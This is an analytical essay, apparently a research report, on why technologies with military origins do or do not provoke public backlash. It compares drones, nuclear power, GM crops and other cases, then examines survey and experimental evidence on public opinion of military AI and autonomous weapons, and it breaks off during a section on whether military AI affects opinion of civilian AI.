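Since 2022 the difference between hobby drones and weapons has almost disappeared. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both adapted civilian models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), which cites Ukrainian commanders who said in 2024 that drones killed more soldiers than any other weapon. Russian pilots have also used small drones with live video to chase civilians in southern Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks were war crimes and crimes against humanity.

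Support for civilian drones in Europe has risen, when it should have fallen if a military use damages opinion of a civilian one. In Germany, 42 per cent favoured civilian drones and 42 per cent opposed them in October 2017, according to BDLI's *Was denken die Deutschen über unbemannte Luftfahrt?* (2017). In 2019, 44 per cent were in favour and 40 per cent against. In the spring of 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 51 per cent were in favour and 28 per cent against. The share who first thought of danger, fear or threat on hearing "drone" fell from 6.5 per cent in 2019 to 2.8 per cent in 2022. By July 2025 support had reached 60 per cent, although many Germans still feared terrorist attacks, according to Table.Media's *BDLI* (2025).

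British support for emergency drones rose from 76 per cent in 2024 to 86 per cent in 2025, according to NATS's *Public support for drones in the UK reaches new heights* (2025). Among the six countries that Stolz and colleagues surveyed in April and May 2022, Poland, which borders Ukraine, had the most favourable opinion of drones.

These figures have weaknesses. An industry association published the German series, and NATS expects drone companies to use the airspace it manages. Stolz and colleagues told participants at the start that the questions were about civilian drones, which may have kept them from thinking about the war. Support could also have risen for other reasons, such as growing familiarity with drones, and might have risen faster without the war.

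More direct evidence comes from Helsinki, where researchers interviewed 350 people in autumn 2025 and 5 per cent associated drones directly with war. An adviser to the city, quoted in Forum Virium Helsinki's *Drone survey results*, called these associations "quite strong" and said that officials should plan for them. But in the accompanying surveys, 91 per cent said they would welcome a drone near their home in a life-saving situation. *Using drones to improve care for HIV-exposed children in Conakry*, a study in Guinea, also describes a positive view of medical drones alongside a lasting image of the "killer drone".

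The war has also made people in Europe worry about unidentified drones that may be spying for Russia. In a parliamentary motion on drone defence, the German Greens cited more than 1,000 suspicious flights in 2025 (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2026). German airports reported 166 flying objects in the first half of 2026, 64 per cent more than a year earlier. As in New Jersey, people first want to know who is flying the drones.

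## Which explanations survive a comparison of the cases?

Each of the five cases suggests its own explanation for the public's reaction, from dread of radiation to everyday usefulness. An explanation that fits one case may fail in another, so a fair comparison requires asking the same questions about all five.

### Seven conditions

Seven conditions could plausibly turn people against a technology with a military past. A "yes" on any of them should make a backlash more likely.

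- Known origin: the public knows that the technology came from the military, or remembers a famous use in war.
- Mass killing: people have seen the weapon kill large numbers, or fear that it could.
- Same hazard: the civilian use can injure people in the same physical way as the weapon.
- Imposed: people cannot avoid exposure by choosing not to use the technology.
- Little benefit: the people exposed see little direct benefit to themselves.
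- Same operator: one institution runs both the military and the civilian side.
- Dispensable: society could still easily do without the technology when the controversy came.

Known origin, mass killing, same hazard and same operator all concern the link with war, while the other three conditions could apply to any technology. If those three explain most of the differences in backlash, a military past matters less than it seems to.

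### Coding the cases

The table covers only civilian uses, because weapons are obviously dangerous. War gases therefore appear as chlorine in drinking water and as police tear gas. Drones have three rows because opinion varies so much by use. Irradiated food has a row because people opposed it even though shoppers could refuse it.

"Part" means that a condition holds for some people or to some degree. If a technology caused no controversy, "dispensable" describes it at the time when opponents had their best opportunity, such as 1992 for GPS, when two activists attacked a satellite with an axe.

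| Civilian use | Known origin | Mass killing | Same hazard | Imposed | Little benefit | Same operator | Dispensable | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US, 1970s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part | Yes | No |
| Irradiated food, 1980s | Part | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chlorinated water | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
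| Police tear gas, 2020 | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2,4,5-T, 1970–85 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPS, 1990s | Part | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internet, 2013 | Yes | No | No | Part | No | No | No | No |
| Rescue drones | Yes | Part | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Police surveillance drones | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
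| Delivery drones | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Local |

Many of these entries are open to argument, and two rows show how.

Nuclear medicine gets "yes" for known origin because the word "nuclear" is in its name, although few patients know that a reactor from the bomb project made the first hospital tracers. Mass killing is "yes" because of Hiroshima. Same hazard is "yes" because radiation from a tracer damages cells in the same way as radiation from a bomb. The tracer's dose is far smaller, so the entry would be "no" if dose matters more than mechanism. Patients choose the scan and hope for a diagnosis, so imposed and little benefit are both "no". Same operator is "part" because the Atomic Energy Commission supplied the material while building weapons, but doctors gave it to patients. Few people depended on these scans during the fallout scare of the 1950s, so the technology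 was dispensable.

The weedkiller 2,4,5-T is harder to code. Americans knew it as half of Agent Orange, so known origin is "yes". US forces sprayed it to kill plants, so mass killing is "no", but veterans and Vietnamese civilians blamed it for cancers and birth defects, which could justify "part". Same hazard is "yes" because the farm product contained the same dioxin. Same operator is "no" because the air force sprayed it in Vietnam and farmers and foresters sprayed it at home, although Dow sold it for both uses. It was dispensable because other weedkillers were available.

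Whether a technology was imposed on people and whether it brought them little benefit depend on which people are considered. A farmer who sprayed 2,4,5-T chose to use it and gained from it, while a family living beside a sprayed forest neither chose it nor gained from it. The table uses the family's position because families like that complained. This risks making the comparison circular, since the people who complain about a technology are usually those who gain little from it.

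### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a backlash if no backlash happens without it, so a row with a backlash and a "no" under the condition is a counterexample. A condition is sufficient if a backlash always follows it, so a row with a "yes" under the condition and no backlash is a counterexample. One clear counterexample is enough to reject either claim.

| Condition | Shows it isn't necessary | Shows it isn't sufficient |
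|---|---|---|
| Known origin | No row in the table | Rescue drones |
| Mass killing | 2,4,5-T | Nuclear medicine |
| Same hazard | Police surveillance drones | Nuclear medicine |
| Imposed | Irradiated food | Chlorinated water |
| Little benefit | No row in the table | No row in the table |
| Same operator | 2,4,5-T | GPS |
| Dispensable | No row in the table | GPS |

Every technology in the table has a military past, so testing whether a known military origin is necessary for backlash requires a case from outside the table. Little benefit is the only condition that matches the last column in every row.

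Conditions may also work in combination. Nuclear medicine has a known origin, a link to mass killing and the same hazard as the bomb, but it met little opposition, so those three conditions together are not enough to provoke a backlash. The table's 11 rows are too few to test other combinations, because seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways and the table contains at most ten of them.

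These tests can show that a condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a backlash, but the condition may still make one more likely. Smoking, for example, is the main cause of lung cancer even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease. To show that a military past raises the odds of a backlash, researchers would need a large sample of technologies, including the many that have been largely forgotten.

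### France

France is a useful check because its reactors match the American ones on most of the conditions. The state atomic agency developed both bombs and reactors, France later adopted an American reactor design, and the public could not opt out. Yet France built the largest nuclear programme in Europe.

France did so despite considerable protest. In *Resistance to new technology* (Bauer, 1995), Dieter Rucht compared protests in four countries from 1975 to 1989. France had 273 anti-nuclear protests, almost as many as West Germany's 301, but they drew only 11,000 participants per million inhabitants, compared with 28,000 in West Germany. In the early 1970s, according to Koopmans and Duyvendak, the French movement had been an example to German campaigners, and French protesters helped to occupy a West German reactor site at Wyhl in 1975. The French movement became marginal after the Socialists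 took office in 1981.

French people were at least as afraid of nuclear power as Americans were. Slovic, Flynn and colleagues (2000) compared views in the two countries in *Nuclear power and the public*, and Palfreman's *Why the French Like Nuclear Energy* reports that their surveys found similar images of radiation and disaster. Palfreman attributes French acceptance to trust in engineers, the need for electricity and local benefits. In Civaux, a village beside a new plant, residents welcomed the jobs.

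Power stations and waste sites make a sharper comparison within France. When engineers began drilling test holes for burying nuclear waste in the 1980s, people rioted in the kind of rural regions that had lobbied for power stations. A senior energy official told Palfreman that people objected less to the risk of a waste site than to the lack of any perceived benefit. The government stopped the work in 1990. Christian Bataille, the politician parliament appointed to resolve the dispute, found that people were much happier with storage from which engineers could later retrieve the waste, so money was not the only issue.

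The need for energy is a weaker explanation. Koopmans and Duyvendak point out that Denmark, where opinion turned against nuclear power, depended more on imported energy than any of the other seven countries they studied, including France. Their political explanation fits France better, because all the major parties supported the programme and opponents had little chance of winning.

The French were also less supportive of nuclear power than is often assumed. L'Echo du Mardi's *Les Français plus que jamais favorables à l'énergie nucléaire* (2023) reports that support for continuing to build nuclear plants averaged only 24 per cent in official surveys from 1977, before reaching 50 per cent in 2022. In November 2024, a survey of 2,000 people by the French nuclear safety regulator, ASNR (2025), found that 48 per cent favoured new plants and 25 per cent opposed them.

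Respondents to the French surveys also rated some uses of radiation as riskier than others. In 2019, 44 per cent rated nuclear power stations a high risk, compared with 18 per cent for medical X-rays and 22 per cent for radiotherapy accidents, according to IRSN (2020), then France's radiation protection institute. Trust in the authorities does not seem to explain the gap. In the 2024 survey, 47 per cent trusted them to protect people from the risks of X-rays and 43 per cent from those of nuclear power stations.

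France therefore shows that the war-related conditions, even combined with imposed exposure, do not guarantee a lasting or successful backlash. It also suggests adding an eighth condition to the table, whether the political system gives opponents a realistic chance of winning. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study, similarly argues that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to bring about anti-nuclear policy.

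### Jet airliners

Britain and Germany developed jet engines for warplanes during the Second World War, and Boeing developed its 707 airliner from the same prototype as a tanker that refuelled bombers in flight. People living near airports objected to jet airliners mainly because of the noise.

In March 1957 the Port Authority, New York's airport operator, extended a six-year ban on jet airliners, according to *Jet Plane Ban*, a newspaper report from that month. Boeing said a suppressor made the 707 no louder than existing airliners, but later evidence contradicted that claim, according to *The Skies Over Queens and the Port Authority's Decision* (Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, 2017). The acoustics expert Leo Beranek recalled being stunned by the noise. Residents near Idlewild airport, now John F. Kennedy, threatened to send mothers with prams onto the runways. In August 1958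 the Port Authority's director sat on a porch near the end of a runway to hear the aircraft for himself.

The Port Authority then let the jets in, but from 1959 it limited takeoff noise to 112 perceived noise decibels, a measure of loudness adjusted for how annoying people find the sound (Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, *Aircraft Noise Engagement History*). Complaints continued as jet traffic grew. The legal historian Grisinger (2022) describes residents who could not sleep, teach or hear a church service. In London, people living near the airport fought plans for night flights by the 707 (Press, *Testing the Noise of Airliner's Jets*, 1960). By 1976 the US government regarded noise as a major constraint on building and expanding airports (FAA).

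Jet passengers chose to fly and got a faster journey, while people under the flight path had no choice about the noise and got little in return. Delivery drones create the same division. Most objectors wanted quieter jets or fewer night flights, which operators and regulators could provide without giving up the aircraft.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered, for example to survive a weedkiller. They did not come from defence work, but European opposition was strong enough that governments approved no new ones for several years from about 1999.

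A user named Charlie examined this case in a comparison of protest movements on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in evidence-based philanthropy. No harmful accident preceded the European campaign. Charlie estimates that protests raised the chance of the halt in approvals by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is a judgement based on a few hours' research per case, and nobody can observe what Europe would have done without the protests.

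European shoppers had reason to feel that others had chosen GM food for them. The first large shipments of GM soya arrived in 1996 mixed with ordinary soya, so anyone buying processed food might eat it unknowingly. Farmers and seed companies gained from crops that were easier to weed, but the food was not noticeably cheaper or tastier. GM crops therefore fit the pattern of imposed exposure and little benefit, and they show that a technology can provoke a backlash without having a military origin.

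GM crops also show that imposed exposure and little benefit are not enough to cause a backlash. Americans ate the same unlabelled soya as Europeans and benefited just as little, but far fewer objected. The United States grows more than 70 million hectares of GM crops, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe. Charlie suggests political reasons for the difference. European campaigners had been organising since the 1980s and were ready when publicity came in 1997 and 1998, elected governments decided on approvals, and Green parties sat in the French and German coalitions.

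GM crops are not an entirely independent case. Bauer thought that resistance to nuclear power had probably shaped resistance to later technologies, because campaigners and governments learn from earlier disputes. If so, opponents of GM crops may have taken some of their organisation and arguments from campaigns against nuclear power, a technology that did have a military origin.

### General theories of resistance

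Bauer and the Harvard professor Calestous Juma both looked for general patterns in resistance to new technology. Bauer compares resistance to acute pain, which signals that something is wrong, draws attention to it and leads to a change in behaviour. He says he is less interested in the causes of resistance than in its effects, but he argues that people react more to the size of a possible disaster, and to whether anyone can control it, than to its probability. He suggests that this may explain why large organised movements opposed nuclear power but not computers. He also argues that people often object more to how officials and companies introduce a technology, including secrecy and exclusion from decisions, than to the technology itself.

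In the review *Appeasing the Luddites*, Welsh found Bauer's book uneven and thought its essays did not quite cohere, which is a good reason not to treat the book as a single tested theory. But its historical examples are useful because some have nothing to do with war. Britain gave up compulsory vaccination in 1907 after 37 years of resistance. Vaccination protects the person who receives it, so people can resist a technology even when it benefits them directly and greatly, if the state imposes it and they cannot see the benefit.

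Juma (2016), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, argues that disputes about health, morality and the environment often also involve unacknowledged economic concerns. He told Spooner, in *When people become innovation’s greatest threats*, that people resist losing income, identity, worldview or power rather than novelty itself. Resistance grows when they expect a few people to benefit while many carry the risk, or expect harm soon and benefits much later. He contrasts two technologies in Africa. Early fears that mobile phones caused cancer faded as people found the phones useful, while many Africans felt that outsiders had developed GM crops without involving them.

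Juma's theory explains opposition from commercial rivals, such as the ice industry's alarm at mechanical refrigeration (TWAS's *Innovation and its enemies*). Rucht gives the nuclear example of David Lilienthal, a former head of the US Atomic Energy Commission who became a spokesman for coal producers and attacked nuclear power as expensive and dangerous. But commercial rivalry cannot explain why Nevadans rejected a waste repository or Texans complained about delivery drones.

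Juma's theory is hard to test because "loss" can describe almost any objection. Someone who dislikes police drones can be said to have lost privacy, and someone who opposes reactors on principle can be said to have suffered a threat to their worldview. His claim about who gets the benefits and who carries the risks is more useful because it can be proved wrong. It fits most of the cases here, but not the American reaction to GM crops.

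### The explanation that fits best

The best-supported explanation is that a backlash is most likely when people face a risk or intrusion that they did not choose and that mainly benefits someone else. Both conditions hold in five of the six table rows with a backlash and in none of the rows without one. The complaints about jet noise and the European campaign against GM crops also fit this explanation.

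People's demands seem to depend on how large a disaster they imagine. Opponents of jet airliners and delivery drones mostly wanted limits on noise and flights, while many opponents of nuclear power wanted no reactors at all. Politics also affects whether opposition lasts, as the decline of the French antinuclear movement shows. The evidence for both claims is thinner because it comes largely from nuclear power.

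A military origin is neither necessary nor sufficient for a backlash. This conclusion is firm because it does not depend on any doubtful entry in the table. War can still add to a backlash by giving people images of disaster, encouraging secrecy, or drawing scientists' attention to a hazard, as the Vietnam War did with 2,4,5-T.

The importance of direct benefit depends much more on how the cases are coded. If electricity counts as a direct benefit to people living near a reactor, nuclear power benefited them and still provoked a backlash. If preventing infections is too invisible to count as a benefit, chlorinated water exposed people without their choice and gave them little benefit, yet provoked no backlash. Splitting the internet by use, as the table does with drones, would instead strengthen the explanation, because bulk collection of phone and internet data was imposed, gave the people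 affected little visible benefit, and led to a change in the law.

The comparison also risks circular reasoning. People who think a technology is risky tend to think it less useful too, so the perceived lack of benefit may be partly a result of the backlash. The table records what people actually receive from the technology to try to avoid this, but whoever fills it in already knows which technologies met opposition. Coders who did not know the outcomes would give a fairer test, which would be easiest to run on obscure technologies.

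## What do people think of military AI?

People have had decades to form opinions of reactors, GPS and the internet, but many have not yet formed one of military AI. In a survey of nine countries in early 2026, 28.5 per cent of French participants said they could not judge any of six military uses of AI. People who did give an opinion accepted most of the uses, but their support fell as the AI came closer to killing without a human decision.

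### From logistics to autonomous weapons

Military AI is any AI system that armed forces use, and much of it is not used to fire weapons. Software can plan deliveries, predict when a truck will break down, search satellite images for vehicles or help jam an enemy's radios. It can also suggest targets and ways to attack them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Since about 1980, some warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly.

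*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) sorts military uses of AI by whether the AI is directly involved in killing and by how much of the decision it takes over from people. A drone that jams radios by itself is highly automated but kills nobody directly. A program that lists buildings to bomb is directly involved in killing, though an officer makes the decision.

Target suggestion software compares satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, and flags places or people that match a pattern. Analysts check the list, a commander approves each strike and a crew carries it out, so a human decides on every attack. But someone with a long list and little time may simply approve what the software proposes. Jungherr and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who supervise automated systems can lose track of what is happening and find it harder to step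 in. Specialists therefore talk about "meaningful human control", which requires a person who understands the system, can stop it and is accountable for the result.

The American air strikes on Iran in 2026 made the use of AI to suggest targets a public issue. According to press reports cited by Jungherr and colleagues, AI helped US forces select targets and hit an unprecedented number of them in a short time. A Washington Post headline on 4 March called Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, "central" to the campaign, although Anthropic was then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Reports of civilian casualties added to the concern. It is hard to tell from press reports how carefully officers checked the suggestions, or whether software, faulty intelligence or human judgement was responsible for any particular death.

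Faster targeting could also affect decisions about war. McCauley (2026) argues in *Promise or peril?* that AI advisory tools could change how commanders weigh the use of violence, creating a serious risk of escalation.

### Six uses in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues asked about six military uses of AI that differ in lethality and automation, whereas most earlier surveys covered only autonomous weapons. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 adult internet users in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Participants rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The last column of the table is a simple average of the nine national averages.

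| Use of AI | Lethal | Degree of automation | UK | US | China | Nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | Decision support | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | Human in the loop | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Autonomous | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
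| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Yes | Decision support | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | Human in the loop | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Autonomous | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

In every country, people rated the three non-lethal uses higher on average than the three lethal ones, and they rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. Average support fell by about 0.35 points across the first five uses, then by another 0.4 when the AI destroyed enemy units with no human involved. Only the last description rules out human involvement. The question about drones that disrupt communications doesn't specify whether anyone supervises them, so the survey measures reactions to full autonomy better than reactions to the steps before it.

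Jungherr and colleagues at one point mistakenly give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5 and report that average support is above it everywhere. The midpoint is 4, and they later correctly treat the British average of 3.89 for the autonomous system as below it. The error affects only that figure, since the next lowest average, Germany's, is 4.15. The British average is also too close to 4 to show clear opposition. Given the 767 answers and how much they varied, its margin of error runs from about 3.75 to 4.03.

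The averages probably overstate support, because they leave out people who could not judge the uses. Their share ranged from 6.6 per cent in China and 7.2 per cent in Taiwan to 28.5 per cent in France. They were more likely to be older, female and less educated, and they tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to machines making life-and-death decisions. The high Chinese scores may also overstate support because some participants there may have been reluctant to criticise the armed forces.

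People's principles did not always match their ratings. Americans' average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7, yet they gave 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The wording may explain part of this, because the question described a "defense system" on a battlefield. Jungherr and colleagues chose that cautious wording and expect an offensive weapon to meet more principled opposition. Many people may also hold a general rule but make an exception for defending their own country.

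### What predicts support

Participants also answered questions about AI, military force and world politics, which let the researchers test what kind of person supports military AI. They combined the answers on each subject into a score from 1 to 7, then used regression, a method that estimates how support changes with one score when the others stay the same. Leaving out age, education and gender, the result for all six uses together was:

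*support* = *country* + 0.45*B* + 0.17*H* + 0.10*R* + 0.10*O* − 0.02*T* − 0.01*P*

*B* is how beneficial people think AI is for society, *H* is how willing they are to accept military force (hawkishness), and *R* is how risky they think AI is. *O* is their confidence in the international order, *T* is their trust in the United States, China and Russia, and *P* is their principled opposition to machines killing without human control. *Country* is a separate baseline for each country.

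For two people in the same country who otherwise give the same answers, the model predicts that one who rates AI's benefits 6 will rate military AI 1.35 points higher than one who rates them 3. A three-point gap in hawkishness would make a difference of about half a point, and the same gap in principled opposition would make almost none.

That last result changes when the researchers look at the autonomous lethal system alone.

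| Score | All six uses | Autonomous lethal system only |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Hawkishness | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Perceived risks of AI | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Principled opposition | −0.01 | −0.13 |

People who object on principle to machines killing are less willing to accept autonomous weapons, but they do not object on those grounds to image analysis or evacuation planning. The campaign phrase "killer robots" describes one real worry, but it is little help in understanding how people see the rest of military AI.

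Jungherr and colleagues conclude that people judge military AI largely as they judge AI in general, and the evidence supports this well. They also suggest that experience with smart toasters may matter more than fear of killer robots. This goes beyond the evidence, because the benefit score measures beliefs about AI's effects on society rather than experience with any product. Two of its four questions are about whether AI will help governments to manage crises and humanity to face existential threats, which are topics close to defence.

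A survey taken at one time also cannot show which opinion came first. Enthusiasm for AI may make people accept its military uses, or one general feeling about AI may shape all their answers, as the affect heuristic predicts.

People who see AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They may think their own country must not leave a dangerous technology to its rivals. Or they may simply see AI as powerful, capable of both good and harm. Some people may also choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make most of the scores rise together. The researchers removed 1,388 participants for rushing or giving suspiciously uniform answers, but such checks would miss milder cases.

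Other research gives more weight to the setting. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that attitudes depend heavily on the field where people encounter AI. People tend to be more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten their rights, as in security and surveillance. The nine-country results are compatible with this, since people who are more optimistic about AI in general tend to give higher ratings, but everyone's ratings rise or fall with what the AI is used for.

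Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, but the effect was small, about 0.05 points of support for each point of trust.

### Why American polls look more hostile

Two American polls taken in February and March 2026 seem to contradict the mild approval in the nine-country survey. One is *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that published the results. The other is Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

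| Poll | Dates and method | Question | American answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jungherr and colleagues | 28 January to 2 March, online | AI identifying "potential targets for future air strikes" | Average of 4.85 out of 7 |
| ITIF | 25 February, online | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% develop and deploy, 49% research only, 13% no research |
| Quinnipiac University | 19 to 23 March, telephone | "the military using AI to select military targets" | 36% support, 51% oppose |
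| Quinnipiac University | 19 to 23 March, telephone | "the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes" | 45% support, 44% oppose |

The different answer scales do not seem to explain the gap. If the American ratings of target identification followed a bell curve, roughly 58 per cent of those who answered would have given it 5 or more, and 22 per cent would have given it 3 or less. About 21 per cent of all respondents gave no rating. Even if all of them were opposed, total opposition would be only about 39 per cent, well short of the 51 per cent Quinnipiac found.

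The wording of the questions probably explains more. Software that "identifies potential targets" leaves the choice of target to someone else, while AI that "selects" targets sounds as if it makes that choice itself. The nine-country survey mentioned the enemy in three of its six questions and safe evacuation in another, but Quinnipiac University did not say whom the military would target or watch. Some people who heard "surveillance" may have imagined being watched themselves. In the ITIF poll, 53 per cent were very concerned about the government using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

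The surrounding questions may have made the American answers more negative. Quinnipiac University asked its military questions after more than 20 others about AI, many of them on job losses, mistrust and data centres. In the ITIF poll, the questions about concern listed only harmful possibilities, including AI that makes errors in high-stakes military situations "with no human to intervene" (Morning Consult, *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance*, 2026).

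Timing may also matter. The nine-country survey ended two days before the Washington Post described Claude's part in the Iran campaign, and Quinnipiac's interviewers began more than two weeks after it. By then, respondents may have taken a question about selecting targets to be about a particular war under a Republican president. Republicans supported AI target selection by 56 to 27 per cent, while Democrats opposed it by 72 to 20. Party loyalty had similarly shaped opinion of NSA surveillance. But nobody asked the same question before and after the strikes, so we cannot tell how much they changed opinion.

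News of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is less likely to have influenced the February poll, since 56 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. Even then, 79 per cent wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans.

Americans in the nine-country survey also strongly supported human control over decisions to kill. In the ITIF poll, 71 per cent agreed that the United States should research AI-controlled weapons even if it never deployed them, which suggests that the public does not reject military AI entirely. Opinion seems least settled on whether AI should help to choose targets that a person then approves, which is the use reported in Iran.

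Opinion also varies with age. In the Quinnipiac poll, adults born between 1997 and 2008 opposed AI target selection by 69 to 24 per cent, while those born before 1946 supported it by 47 to 32. Support also rose with age in the nine-country survey, although older people were more likely to give no rating.

### Experiments on autonomous weapons

Researchers began studying public opinion on autonomous weapons partly because of a legal argument. The Martens Clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague Convention, requires states to respect "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule covers a method of war. Human Rights Watch argued that public revulsion at autonomous weapons was therefore a reason to ban them. Governments have since discussed a ban in treaty talks.

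In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, a majority of Americans, including a majority of military personnel, opposed autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that in an Ipsos survey of 26 countries in December 2018, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, had commissioned the Ipsos survey.

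Polls like these give respondents little or no context about the weapons. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports experiments in which Americans' opposition depended on the circumstances described to them. Respondents were more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so.

Carpenter objected to Horowitz's experiments in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Horowitz replied there in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that real debates would expose people to arguments like the ones he used. He also pointed out that a question about autonomous weapons mixes opinions of these weapons with opinions of weapons in general, since someone who opposes all weapons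 will oppose these too.

The Martens Clause concerns public conscience, and a majority that changes its mind when a rival appears may be expressing fear rather than a moral judgement. But a politician who wants to know how the public would react in an arms race needs to take that fear into account. *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) returned to the question with 2,500 Americans, now that people know more about AI and the world seems less stable. Jungherr and colleagues cite it as evidence that competition with rivals and the rivals' behaviour still increase support for military AI.

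The type of enemy may matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which some participants read about the risk of attacking the wrong target. People in all four countries reacted similarly to this information, and it made no significant difference whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. As in the nine-country survey, people in China were the most supportive.

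An experiment has to vary how much the machine does, and keep the rest of the scenario the same, to separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments that did this with a representative sample of Americans. They measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for the drone operator after a mistake killed civilians.

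In the experiments, changing from human to machine control had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. This is surprising given the February poll, in which 75 per cent said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight. But the poll asked people to judge AI directly, while the experiments compared reactions to different amounts of AI. People may distrust AI in general without thinking a human operator would do much better.

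Autonomy had a greater effect on personal trust, the kind people place in another person. As the machine became more autonomous, people felt less of this trust and also blamed the operator less for civilian deaths. Some of that blame might pass to commanders, politicians or the company that built the system. If it does not, autonomous weapons could make an army's mistakes less politically damaging, which is one of the outcomes that opponents of these weapons fear.

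Opponents of autonomous weapons also differ in what could change their minds. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorts attitudes by whether people hold them as a moral conviction and whether they object to the weapon itself or to its results. An earlier draft (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) named four types of reaction. These types fit the two questions roughly as follows, with invented examples of what each type might think.

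| | Concerned with the weapon itself | Concerned with its results |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral conviction** | Moral instinct: "A machine should never kill a person" | Moral outcome: "It is wrong if more civilians die" |
| **No strong moral conviction** | Technology sceptic: "I don't trust computers with this" | Operational outcome: "It is fine if it works" |

Two waves of a large American election survey showed that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common, but that people opposed them for different reasons. Some people's attitudes depended on results, especially on whether the weapons protected civilians. The principled opposition score in the nine-country survey measures only the objection that machines should not kill, so its small effect on overall support does not show that people are indifferent to civilian deaths. Evidence that AI targeting had killed or spared civilians in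 Iran could change the minds of people who care about results, but would make little difference to those who think a machine should never make the decision to kill.

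## Do military uses of AI change opinion of civilian AI?

In the nine-country survey, people who thought AI was good for society were much more willing to accept its military uses. The survey cannot show whether news of AI in a war also puts people off civilian uses such as chatbots. The best evidence on this comes from 2026, when a public dispute over military contracts led some Americans to switch chatbots but had no clear effect on general opinion of AI.

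### Three explanations for one correlation

People's opinions of civilian and military AI could be linked in three ways:

- Opinion of civilian AI shapes opinion of military AI. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work assumes that an army would find AI useful too.
- Opinion of military AI shapes opinion of civilian AI. Someone who reads that AI picked the target of a strike that killed civilians starts to distrust the chatbot.
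- Something else shapes both. Someone who trusts technology companies likes both kinds of AI, and neither opinion affects the other.

A survey that questions people once cannot tell these apart. Suppose that *C* is a person's opinion of civilian AI and *M* is their opinion of military AI, each measured in standard deviations (a standard unit of spread) from the average, and that the correlation between them is 0.5. Any of these models would produce it:

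- Civilian shapes military: *M* = 0.5*C* + other influences
- Military shapes civilian: *C* = 0.5*M* + other influences
- Something else shapes both: *C* = 0.71*G* + other influences, and *M* = 0.71*G* + other influences

*G* is a general attitude, such as trust in technology companies. The last model gives the same correlation because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A pollster who had only the two sets of answers could not tell which model was correct, however many people took part.

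The models make different predictions when an event directly affects only one opinion. The table gives their predictions if bad news lowers opinion of the AI it concerns by one standard deviation.

| Model | Effect of bad military news on opinion of civilian AI | Effect of bad civilian news on opinion of military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian shapes military | None | −0.5 |
| Military shapes civilian | −0.5 | None |
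| Something else shapes both | None | None |

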